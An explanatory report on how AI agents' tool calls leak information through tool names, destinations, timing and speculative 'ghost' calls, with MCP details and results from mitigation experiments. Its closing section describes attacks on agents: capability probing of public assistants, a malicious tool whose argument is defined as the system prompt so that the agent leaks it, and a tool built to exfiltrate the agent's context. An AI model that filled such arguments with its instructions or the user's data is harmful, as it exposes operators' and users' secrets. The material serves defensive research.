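# What AI agents' tool use reveals through tool names, timing and call counts

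## What a tool call reveals when its content is hidden

An AI agent is a language model that acts through other software. It can search the web, read a calendar, query a database or open a record in a company system. Each function or outside service it can use is a tool, and each use is a tool call. Organisations commonly protect the text of these calls by encrypting it on the network, removing names from it or deleting it from their logs. Someone who never reads that text can still learn about the person or organisation behind the agent from the tools that exist and the timing and number of calls.

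Security researchers call such a route a side channel, meaning that information leaks through a system's behaviour rather than the content it sends. Around 2000, early work on website fingerprinting showed that an eavesdropper could often tell which page a person was loading over an encrypted connection from the sizes of the files returned. *Side-Channel Leaks in Web Applications*, by Shuo Chen, Rui Wang and colleagues (2010), extended the idea to interactive health, tax and investment sites. Each click or keystroke triggered an exchange of a characteristic size, from which an eavesdropper could infer a user's illness or family income despite the encryption. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* collects three papers that apply the same reasoning to language models, using response times and packet sizes.

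### The agent loop and the Model Context Protocol

A language model only produces text. A surrounding program, the runtime, carries out actions such as opening a network connection. At the start of a session, the runtime gives the model a tool catalogue, which lists each available tool's name, description and accepted arguments. The model reads the catalogue along with the user's request, then either writes an answer or proposes a call, which consists of a tool name and values for the arguments. The runtime executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then proposes another call or finishes.

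*Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form of this loop, in which the model waits for each result before it continues. This makes the loop simple but slow when a task needs many calls. It also helps anyone watching, because the calls arrive one at a time, each with its own time, size and place in the sequence. An observer's trace is the ordered record of calls that the observer can assemble.

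Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that gives all tools a common interface. In MCP, servers offer tools, clients communicate with servers, and a host creates the clients, controls their connections and enforces the user's consent. Tool use relies mainly on two messages. A client sends `tools/list` to request a server's catalogue of tools, and `tools/call` to run one of them, specifying its name and arguments.

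In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool definition contains a unique name, a plain-language description and a schema for the arguments. It can also include a display title, icons, an output format and notes on behaviour. The specification recommends limiting names to 128 characters, and its examples include `DATA_EXPORT_v2` and `admin.tools.list`, which a person can read as easily as a model can. A server may return different tool lists to callers with different permissions, so a list can reflect the caller's job.

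Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the current version, 2026-07-28, on the date in its name. In November 2026, Model Context Protocol gave 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version. Several of the July changes affect what an observer can record. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the opening handshake and the session identifier were removed. Each request now stands alone and carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities. Clients should also include their own name and version. A server can therefore no longer use a protocol session to link a user's calls, but it can still link them by the access credential sent with each request or by a reference number that the model passes from one call to the next.

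The same version also puts the tool's name where more machines can easily read it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which covers connections to remote servers, a client sends every message as a separate HTTP request and copies the message type and the tool name from the body into two headers. In this shortened call to an invented parental-leave tool, the two headers stand above the body:

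```text
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_parental_leave_balance

{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_parental_leave_balance",
            "arguments": {"employee": "7f3a"}}}
```

Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Header Standardization for Streamable HTTP Transport* (2026) proposed these headers so that load balancers, gateways, rate limiters and monitoring tools can sort and count calls without parsing the body. A server's developer can also mark individual arguments to be copied into headers, such as the customer identifier `acme-corp` in one of the proposal's examples. The proposal warns developers not to mark passwords or personal data, because proxies and logging systems along the way can see the values. It adds that Base64, the encoding for unusual characters, provides no confidentiality.

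HTTPS encrypts the headers, including the tool name, along with the body, so a network operator without the keys can't read either. The tool name is readable only on machines that decrypt the traffic, but a large company may run several of these between an agent and a tool, and each may keep its own log.

### Content, destination and metadata

Mohammadi and colleagues distinguish three channels through which a tool call can disclose information. The first is the arguments, the literal payload, which together with the returned results make up the call's content. The second is the destination, which is the host, endpoint or document collection the call goes to. The third is metadata, which covers other facts about the call, such as the tool name, size, time, order and number of retries.

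A tool call's destination can reveal its topic. Mohammadi and colleagues observe that if an agent routes a search to a collection on human-resources leave, oncology or immigration, the choice of collection shows how the agent understood the request, even when the query is empty. They are more cautious about metadata, whose usefulness depends on the deployment. It becomes exploitable when destinations differ clearly from one another, when customers share a cache, or when logs record which lines of work the agent pursued and dropped.

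Retries create metadata that nobody intended to produce. When a tool rejects a badly formatted date, MCP clients should pass the error back to the model so it can correct the date and try again. A server may also reply that it needs further input, such as a confirmation from the user, and the client then resends the original call with the answer attached. An observer who cannot read the messages may still see two requests instead of one and, if the user had to respond, a gap between them about as long as a person takes to answer.

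Whether information counts as content or metadata is partly an engineering choice. When a client copies an argument into a header, the same value is content in the body and routing information in the header. When a client reads a file through MCP instead of calling a tool, the `Mcp-Name` header contains the file's address, including its folder and file names.

The usual protections cover a call's content, and each protects it for only part of its route. Encryption in transit (TLS, for HTTPS) hides arguments, results and headers from anyone between the two ends of a connection, but it doesn't hide the destination, the timing or the approximate sizes. It also ends at the tool provider, which has to read the call to answer it.

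Redaction replaces sensitive words, either before the call is sent or later in the stored logs. A simple redactor searches free text for patterns such as phone numbers. Mohammadi and colleagues tested one of this type among other controls, and it leaves structured arguments and destination fields unchanged. An output filter checks the agent's answer before the user receives it, but after the calls have been sent.

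Side-channel leakage differs from leakage through a tool call's arguments. Sometimes the tool needs the data in the arguments. *Shadow Data in Tool Calls* (Shabista, Gupta and Raunak, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up the weather at a doctor's office and sends the office's exact coordinates to a third party. Sometimes an attacker has planted an instruction in a web page that leads the agent to copy a secret into a search query. In both cases, a person or a program can find the data in the arguments and remove it, and MCP's guidance that clients should show tool inputs to the user before making the call serves that purpose. Inspecting the arguments doesn't prevent side-channel leakage, because they may be harmless or empty.

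### One question, five observers

In an invented example, an employee named Ana asks her company's agent at 9:02 on a Monday how much parental leave she could take from September. The agent first searches a document collection named `hr-leave`, which an outside search service hosts on servers shared by many customers. It then calls `get_parental_leave_balance` at a personnel software vendor. The call fails because the date is badly formatted, so the agent calls again. Finally, it checks Ana's calendar for September.

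The company has taken care to hide the text of its tool calls. Every connection uses TLS. The document search sends an empty query and fetches the newest files in the collection. The vendor has no names and stores employees' leave balances under opaque numbers. The company's own log omits the arguments and results of each call.

Mohammadi and colleagues model such a situation by writing S for the full trace of calls the runtime has sent and O<sub>i</sub>(S) for the part that observer i can recover, which they call the observer's projection. The observers in their model include the provider, the network, the runtime log, the co-tenant (another customer on the same servers) and an auditor, who sees whatever the runtime records. The table below treats the auditor as a log reader and adds the agent's own user.

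| Observer | What this observer can usually record | What stays out of view | What Ana's question discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool provider (here the personnel-software vendor) | Tool name, customer account, arguments, times, sizes | Calls to other providers | Someone at this company, under a number that will recur, is checking parental leave |
| Network operator | Destination, times, sizes, retries | Arguments, results and, under TLS, the tool name | The company's agent has contacted a personnel-software vendor twice within seconds |
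| Log reader | Every call in order, with tool name, collection, user account and errors | Arguments and results, if the company removes them | Ana went from leave policy to parental-leave balance to her September calendar |
| Co-tenant on shared servers | Delays, traces of use in shared caches, leftover effects on rate limits | Names, text and, in most cases, the customer responsible | Another customer is using the document service at 9:02 |
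| The agent's own user | Her question and the answer, plus the catalogue and the calls if the application displays them | The records that the other observers keep | The company has a tool called `absence_risk_score` |

In this example, someone reading the log can infer the most, although the log contains none of the text. Each of the three calls is ordinary for a company agent, but seen in order and alongside Ana's account, they suggest a pregnancy or an adoption that she may not have announced. Anyone in the company with access to the log, perhaps including her manager, can draw that conclusion. Removing arguments from the log was sensible, but it left in place the columns that make this inference possible.

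The vendor sees less, but its view is the hardest to restrict because it runs the tool and has to know which function to execute. It does not know Ana's name, but if she asks about the same subject again on Thursday, it can see that the request came from the same number. It can also compare the total with last month's. A provider that runs several tools in the catalogue sees more of the trace.

How much the network operator learns depends on where the agent runs. If the agent runs on a company server, its connections come from that server's address, so the operator learns about the company but not about Ana. If it runs on her laptop, the operator can link the connections to her. The operator also learns more if the vendor's host serves only leave management than if it also handles payroll and travel expenses.

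The co-tenant has the weakest evidence. A slow response at 9:02 could have many causes, so a single observation is nearly worthless. Such observations become useful when the co-tenant can repeat them or already knows which other customer shares the server.

In Ana's row, the leak runs in the opposite direction, from the organisation to the employee. MCP's guidance recommends that applications make clear which tools the model can use and mark when it invokes one. This is good practice for consent, but it also means that an employee who opens the list learns that her employer scores absence risk, even if the agent never calls that tool. Because the guidance is optional, an application may show Ana only the final answer. She would then know less about the calls that concern her than the person who reads her employer's logs.

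The table omits the company that runs the language model. This company receives the question, the catalogue and the results as text, so it would learn little more from a side channel. Mohammadi and colleagues trust the model in their analysis and leave its provider to later work. That is a large assumption for an organisation that rents its model from another company. Contracts or local hosting would address this risk better than measures against metadata leakage.

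### Counting what an observer learns

Researchers compare such leaks by measuring them in bits. One bit is the amount of information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Suppose Ana's agent has eight tools and an observer considers each equally likely to be called. An observer who learns which tool the agent called gains log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits, because halving eight possibilities three times leaves one.

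An observer who can narrow down which tool was called, but not identify it, gains less information. If the network operator can see only that the call went to the personnel-software vendor, and that vendor runs two of the eight tools, the operator gains log<sub>2</sub> 8 − log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 2 bits. A difference in packet size between the two tools could supply the third bit by showing which one was called.

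Agents use some tools more often than others, and rare calls reveal more than common ones. Learning of an event that had probability p yields log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits. If one call in 64 at Ana's company concerns parental leave, seeing that call yields log<sub>2</sub> 64 = 6 bits. If half of all calls are calendar lookups, seeing one yields 1 bit. The amount also depends on what the observer already knew. When an agent has only one tool, the tool's name adds nothing once the observer knows that a call took place, although the time of the call and the existence of the tool may still be informative.

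Bits measure how much an observer's uncertainty shrinks, not how much harm the disclosure could do. In the eight-tool example, a weather lookup and a parental-leave lookup each disclose 3 bits, but only the parental-leave lookup could affect Ana's next promotion.

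## Which parts of a call leak most, and why later filtering fails

Mohammadi and colleagues compared how much an observer learns from a call's arguments, destination and metadata. They had an adversary guess the hidden topic of a task from the agent's calls, and hid parts of the calls to see which ones the adversary relied on. They then tested twelve ways of controlling what reached the adversary. The study focuses on calls that an agent sends early to save time. These calls reveal more to observers than the agent's task requires, and the agent can't take them back.

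### Calls an agent sends in advance

To speed up the standard one-call-at-a-time loop, engineers have borrowed a technique from processors and storage systems. The runtime predicts which calls the agent will probably make next and sends these speculative calls while the model is still reasoning. If the model then requests one of them, the result is already available. The runtime discards any unused results.

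Many predictions are wrong. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate While You Reason*, trained two small models to predict their own next calls. Their system can reuse a result only if the predicted tool name and every argument match the call the agent then makes. The trained models' predictions matched 61% and 66% of the time, so the results of more than a third of the predicted calls would have gone unused. Some of those calls would have differed from the real one by only a word or a date, and would have disclosed little extra.

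The agent in Mohammadi and colleagues' study speculated more. It typically proposed eight candidate calls per task and left an average of 82–89% of them unused.

Their main example is a user who asks about the penalty for breaking a lease early. Within a quarter of a second, the runtime sends three calls: web searches for tenants' rights and termination penalties and for nearby apartments, and a request to another service for current personal-loan rates. The agent writes its answer from the tenants' rights search alone. The user sees an ordinary question and answer, but the search company now has a record of an apartment search, and the loan service has a record of someone interested in borrowing. The user mentioned neither moving nor debt; both were the runtime's guesses, and the records exist whether or not those guesses were right.

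Mohammadi and colleagues call the two unused requests ghost tool calls. Designers of speculative systems have tended to treat such calls as harmless. *Speculate with Memory* (2026), which presents one such system, states that wrong predictions are "silently discarded, introducing no new failure modes". This is true of the agent's answer, which is the same with or without speculation, but the loan service still has its record.

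### The extra record that speculation leaves

Mohammadi and colleagues call the full trace, S, the issued trace. They contrast it with the committed trace, C, which contains only the calls whose results the agent used. In the lease example, S has three calls and C has one.

To find out what speculation disclosed to observer i, they compare what that observer recorded, O<sub>i</sub>(S), with what it would have recorded if the runtime had sent only the committed calls from the start, O<sub>i</sub>(C). The difference is the marginal exposure:

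Δ<sub>i</sub> = O<sub>i</sub>(S) \ O<sub>i</sub>(C)

The backslash means everything in the first record that is missing from the second. Δ contains the apartment search for the search company and the loan request for the loan service, which received nothing else.

Deleting the unused calls from a log doesn't give O<sub>i</sub>(C), because ghost calls also affect the calls around them. They fill shared caches, count towards rate limits and change response times. Measuring marginal exposure in a real deployment therefore requires a separate run with speculation turned off. Speculative calls that the agent ends up using can also add to the exposure. A provider that stores only arguments and destinations records the same thing whether or not the call was speculative, but one that stores times will see the call arrive earlier.

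Mohammadi and colleagues also measured what someone could infer from the extra records, since a list of the records doesn't show this. An adversary reads an observer's record and tries to name the sensitive topic behind the task. The recovery rate is the share of cases in which it succeeds, and is meaningful only when compared with the rate for blind guessing. The increase in recovery between O<sub>i</sub>(C) and O<sub>i</sub>(S) is the adversary's inference advantage.

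In this model, later filtering fails if an observer keeps its own records outside the runtime's control, because the runtime can't remove a call from those records after sending it. A runtime can often prevent or undo a change of state, for instance by holding back an email until the agent is sure or by cancelling a booking, but it can't erase a call from the loan service's log. This argument applies only when the observer keeps an independent record, so a company can still usefully clean its own log if nobody has read or copied it yet.

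Restricting calls to read-only tools fails for a related reason. In *Speculative Interaction Agents*, Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026) designed voice assistants that start work while the user is still speaking. Tools that only read information can run immediately, while tools that change something wait until the user has finished and the model has settled its plan. This prevents the assistant from sending a message based on half a sentence. It wouldn't have stopped either ghost call in the lease example, because the apartment and loan-rate lookups were both read-only.

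*SPECMEM* (2026), which describes a later speculative system and cites the work on ghost calls, acknowledges that speculation carries privacy risks. As a safeguard, the system delays tools that someone has declared unsafe, but the paper's stated reason is to prevent irreversible actions. A developer thinking about irreversible actions would have little reason to declare an apartment search unsafe.

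### Twelve policies for the same calls

Mohammadi and colleagues placed a monitor between the agent and every outside connection. Before a call leaves, the monitor checks whether the call is speculative, how sensitive its arguments and destination are, and how likely the agent is to need it. It can then send the call unchanged, rewrite it, answer it locally, hold it or refuse it. If a label is missing, the monitor holds or refuses the call.

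They compared twelve policies, ranging from "no control", which sends every candidate call, to "no speculation", which sends only the calls in the agent's final plan.

Three policies leave the text of an outgoing call unchanged. The read-only limit is the rule from Hooper and colleagues. The allow-list permits calls to approved tools. Late scrubbing removes sensitive material from the trace after the agent has chosen its plan. A fourth policy, early scrubbing, applies the simple free-text redactor described earlier to the call before it goes out.

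Rewriting replaces sensitive arguments with generic ones before the call is sent, so the lease query might become a general query about housing. Local substitution sends the call to a stand-in within the organisation, such as its own search index, so the outside provider receives nothing. Deferral holds a speculative call if the agent's stated confidence that it will need the call is below a threshold. If the agent later chooses the branch that needs the call, the monitor reviews it again.

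The other three policies block calls. One refuses every call with a sensitive label. Two use taint tracking, which marks data from sensitive sources and follows where it goes. The simpler version looks for marked text anywhere in a call, and the finer version tracks each field separately.

### How the policies performed

The prototype had five tools: web search, document retrieval, calendar lookup, customer-database lookup and email search. Each task had a hidden label for a topic in an area such as health, law, employment or finance. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, played the adversary. It read what the provider would have recorded and picked one label from a list of 30. Blind guessing would succeed 3.3% of the time, a recovery rate of 0.033.

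In the first experiment, the researchers wrote 30 tasks by hand and fixed the agent's final plan for each, so that only the ghost calls differed between the two end points. Recovery was 0.44 without speculation and 0.97 with it. The allow-list, the read-only limit and late scrubbing all left it at 0.97. Rewriting reduced it to 0.53, and local substitution reduced it to 0.42.

Speculation added much less when a language model planned the calls. On 30 tasks, recovery rose from 0.34 without speculation to 0.49 with it. The researchers then built a set of 150 tasks, where chance recovery is 0.0067. They recorded the model's candidate calls three times per task and replayed the same candidates through every policy, giving 450 trials per policy. Recovery was 0.08 without speculation and 0.10 with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.052). The increase from 0.44 to 0.97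 is therefore a poor estimate of what speculation would add in a working agent.

The table gives the recovery rate for each policy. The last two columns come from a separate run on 30 health, employment and finance tasks. In that run, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also graded the agent's answers. A dash means the researchers did not report that combination.

| Policy | Fixed plan, 30 tasks | Model plans, 30 tasks | Replay, 150 tasks | Graded run: recovery | Graded run: task success |
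|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Allow-list | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Read-only limit | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Late scrubbing | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Early scrubbing | – | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Taint tracking, whole call | – | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Taint tracking, by field | – | – | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
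| Blocking sensitive calls | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| Deferral | – | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| No speculation | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Rewriting | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| Local substitution | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

The ranking of the controls is more consistent than the exact numbers. The allow-list, the read-only limit and both kinds of scrubbing score close to having no control in every column where they appear. In the replay, rewriting and local substitution reduced recovery with p below 0.0001. The other differences are less certain. Mohammadi and colleagues report that the read-only limit was significantly worse than no control (p = 0.035), but they made eleven such comparisons, and a standard correction would require p below about 0.0045 for significance. Their data support the claim that the read-only limit doesn't help, but not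 that it makes things worse.

A recovery rate of 0.10 depends heavily on the list of labels, so it doesn't show that the leak is harmless. When the researchers gave the adversary a shorter list, with the true label and ten unrelated ones, it chose correctly 90–93% of the time with no control in place, against a chance rate of 9%. This shorter test is closer to the situation of an observer who has already narrowed the possibilities, such as a manager wondering whether Ana is pregnant or just planning a holiday.

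Under local substitution in the fixed-plan experiment, about one call per task still reached an outside provider, and recovery stayed at 0.42. The zeros come from a separate run of the 150 tasks, in which no calls reached a provider, so the adversary had nothing to read. When the agent chose a branch in that run, the prototype kept using the local result instead of making the real call. An organisation can do the same only where its local substitute is good enough to replace the outside service.

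It is unclear from the task-success scores whether a substitute would be good enough. The scores range from 0.77 to 0.83 with overlapping margins of error, so no policy clearly lowered task success. But thirty tasks are too few to rule out a modest drop, and the tools in this run were simulated. A vague query to a real search engine may well return worse results. The researchers repeated the privacy test with DuckDuckGo, a live search engine, and rewriting reduced recovery from 0.49 to 0.04, much as it had with simulated tools.

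They also tried 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents. On the 20 tasks with a sensitive topic, recovery was 0.75 with no control and zero with either rewriting or local substitution. On the 46 neutral tasks, the adversary could answer that there was no sensitive topic, but with no control it still named one about a third of the time. An observer who infers sensitive topics from tool calls will therefore sometimes attribute them to people whose tasks involve none.

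#### The weak labeller

Several of the policies depend on labels for how sensitive each argument is, but the prototype's automatic labeller marked every argument "intent-revealing" without reading it. On a sample of 394 calls, it agreed with Claude Opus 4.7's labels for only 31% of arguments. The rewriting results therefore roughly show what happens when a monitor rewrites everything. A company that wants to rewrite only the sensitive arguments would need a better labeller, and that labeller's mistakes would let some calls through.

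Mohammadi and colleagues simulated such mistakes by changing about 20% of the sensitive labels to "public". With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the adversary, recovery was 0.06 under rewriting and 0.08 under local substitution, compared with 0.12 under no control. Both policies still reduced recovery, but local substitution's advantage over no control shrank to 0.04.

More selective rewriting seems possible. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) presents a program that compares a call's arguments with what the tool needs and removes, generalises, replaces or shortens the rest. If an agent asks for the weather at a named cancer centre and includes its street address, the program sends only "New York, NY". In a test on 307 calls from three older models, it reduced a privacy-cost score by 81–92% while keeping the arguments valid for the tool, with a median delay of 1.77 milliseconds. The score adds up the sensitive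 items in a call, weighted by type and recipient. It doesn't measure whether an adversary could still guess the topic, so it isn't comparable with a recovery rate. Instructions to the models worked less well, leaving unnecessary sensitive data in 36–76% of calls, down from 81–88%.

#### The price of giving up speculation

An organisation can avoid all ghost calls by turning speculation off. The speed it loses depends on how long its agent waits for tools. In one test in *ETA* (2026), with a model that reasoned at length before acting, tools accounted for 4.1% of the running time. Even if speculation had hidden all of that waiting, the agent would have run only 1/(1 − 0.041) = 1.043 times as fast.

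Other agents have more speed to lose. *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (2026) cites an estimate that tools account for 35–61% of total latency in some representative agents. Its method cut latency by 18.59% on a set of customer-service tasks, partly by skipping waits for tools and partly by skipping some of the larger model's work. Hooper and colleagues report speed-ups of 1.3 to 2.2 times for their voice assistants.

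When speculation saves time, rewriting seems to keep most of the saving. In a test by Mohammadi and colleagues, where each task had at least three parallel speculative calls, speculation cut the median time by 12.3% with no control, 11.3% with rewriting and 9.6% with local substitution.

### Arguments, destinations and tool names

To find out which part of a call gave the topic away, Mohammadi and colleagues hid different parts of the record from the adversary. They used nine tasks and no privacy controls:

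| What the adversary saw | Topics recovered |
|---|---|
| Everything | 9 of 9 |
| Arguments and tool names | 9 of 9 |
| Destinations and tool names | 5 of 9 |
| Tool names only | 3 of 9 |

Arguments were clearly the strongest source here. The order of the other two is less certain because there were only nine tasks. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 70% for three out of nine and about 21% to 86% for five out of nine.

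In a larger test on 30 tasks, the researchers replaced every tool name with a placeholder and left the rest of the record visible. Recovery was 0.49 with or without the names, so the names added nothing for an observer who could already read the arguments and destinations. This is compatible with the adversary recovering three topics from names alone. The nine-task test is closer to the situation of someone reading a log without arguments or destinations, who has only the names.

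The five tools also had generic names, and a name like "web search" fits almost any topic. Learning which of five tools an agent called provides at most log<sub>2</sub> 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, while identifying one of 30 equally likely topics takes log<sub>2</sub> 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. A sequence of calls can provide more. The study did not test specific names like `get_parental_leave_balance`, which reveal the topic directly.

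Destinations revealed little that the arguments had not already revealed. Many of the web addresses in the 150-task set contained the topic in plain words. When the researchers replaced them with neutral addresses in one run, recovery with no control did not change meaningfully, going from 0.11 to 0.13. An agent's destinations can still matter when its arguments are uninformative. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) examines how an agent's private context affects the web pages and links it chooses, and how websites could use those choices to learn about the user.

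Arguments also leak without speculation. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) gave research agents 1,001 questions, most of which required both private company documents and public web pages. The adversary saw only the agent's web queries, in order. In one example, an agent searches the web twice for a grocery company's traffic growth in 2020, finds the answer in a private document, and then includes the 15% figure in a third web search about something else. None of the three queries states the company's growth, but an adversary who reads them together can work it out.

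With a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the adversary recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of cases. Gurung and colleagues then trained the model with a penalty for queries that leaked, which reduced the rate to 6.5% and raised the share of correct answers from 48.7% to 58.1%. The agent chose to make every query in this setting, so turning off speculation wouldn't have helped.

### Log readers, network operators and other customers

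The results so far are for a tool provider, which can read the whole call. Mohammadi and colleagues also tested three observers that can see less.

The log reader did almost as well as the provider, though it saw only the tool name, a 20-character summary of each argument, the monitor's decision and the call's approximate duration. Averaged over all twelve policies, it recovered 0.24 of the topics, compared with 0.26 for the same model reading the provider's full record. Shortening the arguments gave little protection. In the lease example, the first 20 characters of the query still include "tenant rights lease". The monitor's notes may also help the reader, because a rewritten call suggests that the original was sensitive. The test doesn't show how much someone could recover from a log without arguments, like the one at Ana's company.

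A log's disclosures depend on what its designers record in it. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for systems of several cooperating agents, found sensitive data in both tool inputs and logs in more than 60% of scenarios, while the answers shown to users contained almost none. Logs leaked more than tool inputs because they included the model's reasoning, which sometimes contained private details that the model then left out of what it sent.

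The network observer saw hosts, ports, sizes and times, and recovered 4% of the topics, about the same as chance (3.3%). This is only weak evidence that network traffic is safe, because the tasks did not use hostnames specific to a customer or topic, which Mohammadi and colleagues say a network observer would need. Studies of real encrypted traffic have found that network observers can do far better (see "Timing and traffic patterns").

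The co-tenant test checked whether another customer could learn a topic by probing a shared cache for traces of earlier requests. An adversary who knew the possible labels and had a hand-built set of probes recovered all nine topics. An adversary who had to learn the patterns from examples recovered none, but success was impossible because each label had only one task, and holding that task out for testing removed the label's only example. The first adversary's perfect score is also artificial, since a real co-tenant would rarely have such well-matched probes. The test shows that a shared cache can reveal the topic, but not how often an outsider could exploit it.

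None of the twelve policies limits what the provider of a rented model sees. The provider sees even the candidate calls that the monitor later blocks.

A better-prepared adversary could probably learn more than most of the figures here indicate. On one set of traces from all twelve policies, Claude Opus 4.7 recovered 0.33 of the topics, and GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model from OpenAI, recovered 0.22. A simple statistical classifier trained on labelled traces from the same set reached 0.65. A tool provider or an employer with months of records might build something similar.

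The order of the channels also reflects how the researchers built their tasks. They had a language model expand templates on sensitive topics, so the topic usually appeared in the arguments. In one set of 30 tasks, they gave every tool a generic address and put the sensitive information only in the arguments, so the adversary's recovery of 1.00 with no control could only have come from the arguments. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) likewise found that leakage from parts of an agent other than its memory varied with the channel and the provider. At Ana's company, an observer would learn far more from the collection name `hr-leave` and the tool name `get_parental_leave_balance` than from the arguments.

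## Tool names and the fact that a tool exists

The tools in Mohammadi and colleagues' experiments had generic names, but developers often choose specific ones because the model has to pick the right tool from a list. Anyone else who sees that list can learn about the organisation before the agent calls a tool.

### What a catalogue gives away

Suppose that Ana's company makes medical sensors and that Ben works in its legal department. His agent has six tools, all invented for this example:

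| Tool name | What a reader could infer |
|---|---|
| `salesforce_find_account` | The company keeps customer records with Salesforce, so a fake Salesforce login page might fool its staff |
| `falcon2_trial_results` | A product called Falcon 2 has reached trials, perhaps before any announcement |
| `legal_hold_search_berlin` | The company is preserving documents for a lawsuit or investigation that involves Berlin |
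| `st_marys_renewal_terms` | St Mary's is a customer, and its contract is due for renewal |
| `approve_counsel_invoice` | Ben can approve outside lawyers' bills, so he is probably fairly senior |
| `search_docs` | Almost nothing |

These inferences can be wrong; for example, the Berlin case may have closed two years ago without anyone removing the tool. Combinations of names also support guesses. A lawyer with access to both a legal hold and the trial results of an unreleased product may be working on a dispute about that product. If a colleague's catalogue lacks those two tools, that suggests Ben is on the case and the colleague isn't.

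The rest of a tool's definition can reveal what a carefully chosen name hides. The name `search_docs` is harmless, but the tool's description might read "Search the due-diligence files for the Orion acquisition". An argument's allowed values may name the company's three laboratories, and an icon may show the vendor's logo.

Software between the server and the model can also make a tool's name more specific. The Model Context Protocol doesn't require tool names to be unique across servers, so it recommends that clients combining several servers distinguish duplicates, for instance by adding a server identifier. Adobe's *Tool naming conventions* gives the example `billing-mcp__create_invoice`. A prefix like this can add a vendor or project name that the tool's developer left out.

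### How names reach other people

The application's interface is the most visible place where a tool's name can appear. An application can show Ben a tool's display title, such as "Document search", while the model receives a longer name. Applications that display the raw name also expose it in screenshots and on shared screens.

Error messages often include the tool's name. When a tool fails, the Model Context Protocol's official Python library uses the text "Error executing tool", followed by the tool's name. If the application forwards that text to an outside crash-reporting service, the service receives the name too.

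A tool's name can enter a log even if the agent never had access to the tool. Model Context Protocol requires clients that connect to remote servers to discard a tool if its definition incorrectly marks an argument for copying into a header, and recommends that they log a warning with the tool's name and the reason. A company that looks only at logged calls would miss this warning.

A shared cache can deliver one user's tool list to another. Since July 2026, every list response has had to include a `cacheScope` field. According to Model Context Protocol, "public" lets a shared gateway store the list and serve it to any user, while "private" reserves it for the requesting user's client. A missing field defaults to "public". If a server builds Ben's list from his permissions but labels it "public", the gateway can serve it to Ana. *List TTL Migration*, a guide for Go developers, warns of this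 mistake.

A server's tool list can also change during a session. To be notified of changes, a client opens a long-lived stream to the server. The notice contains no tool names, but the client then normally requests the new list. Anyone who can compare the two lists learns what the company added and roughly when. If `legal_hold_search_berlin` appears on a Tuesday afternoon, the company probably opened the legal matter shortly before. A network operator can't read any of this under TLS, but may notice a short message on a long-open connection, followed by a larger list response than before.

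Some changes to the tool list reflect what the user has just done. In *MCP*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a contributor describes servers that add tools after the user logs in or once they recognise the type of software project. An observer who sees the new tools can infer the login or the project type. The July version restricts this. According to Model Context Protocol, lists no longer vary by connection, and they must not change as a side effect of earlier requests on the same connection. Lists may still change over time or differ according to the caller's credential, so a login that produces a new credential can still produce a new list. The draft of the next version, as posted online in November 2026, keeps these rules.

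### Asking the agent about itself

Someone without access to the catalogue can ask the agent what it can do. Akamai, which sells security products for websites and AI applications, tested this in 2026 on public chat assistants at more than 170 web hosts. The hosts came from Cisco's Umbrella list of 500,000 popular domains, and dozens were in the top 100,000. Akamai chose assistants built by specialist vendors and sent each prompt as a single plain question, without any attack technique.

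Questions about what the assistant could do succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 40% for questions about which requests it had to refuse. When Akamai asked whether the assistant could search documents or a knowledge base, 54% of the prompts succeeded, and all the replies to those prompts confirmed that it could. A knowledge-base search is a tool, so these replies disclosed that a tool exists.

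Akamai is a vendor, and its study's conclusion that companies urgently need runtime protection suits its business. The 85% figure is less alarming than it looks, because a public assistant is supposed to tell visitors how it can help. Akamai acknowledges that not every answer was sensitive. An answer such as "I can check your order" describes an ability without giving the tool's exact name, and a model may claim an ability it lacks.

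Akamai considers its results a lower bound, since a patient attacker could ask follow-up questions or invent a pretext. That is plausible for the assistants it tested. Akamai also suggests that custom-built assistants may be at least as exposed, but it left them out of its sample, so the percentages don't describe an internal agent like Ben's.

The answers about forbidden requests may be more useful to an attacker than the 40% figure suggests. Assistants mentioned categories such as internal systems and unauthorised actions. An assistant that says it isn't allowed to change customer records hints that it is connected to them.

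*Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025), a paper by independent researchers, describes a way to extract an agent's hidden instructions, called the system prompt. The paper notes that current models are fairly good at refusing direct requests for these instructions. The attacker instead adds a tool to the agent and defines one of its arguments as the system prompt. When the agent calls the tool, the model fills in the argument as routinely as it would fill in a city for a weather lookup, and this sends the instructions to the attacker.

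*ContextLeak* (2026) describes an attack that uses a malicious tool to target the agent's whole working context, including the names and descriptions of the user's other installed tools. The attacker words the malicious tool's name and description so that the attack works across many requests and tool catalogues. To prepare, the attacker runs a copy of the target agent and simulates "shadow users", each with a different context. The attacker doesn't need to know which language model the victim's agent uses.

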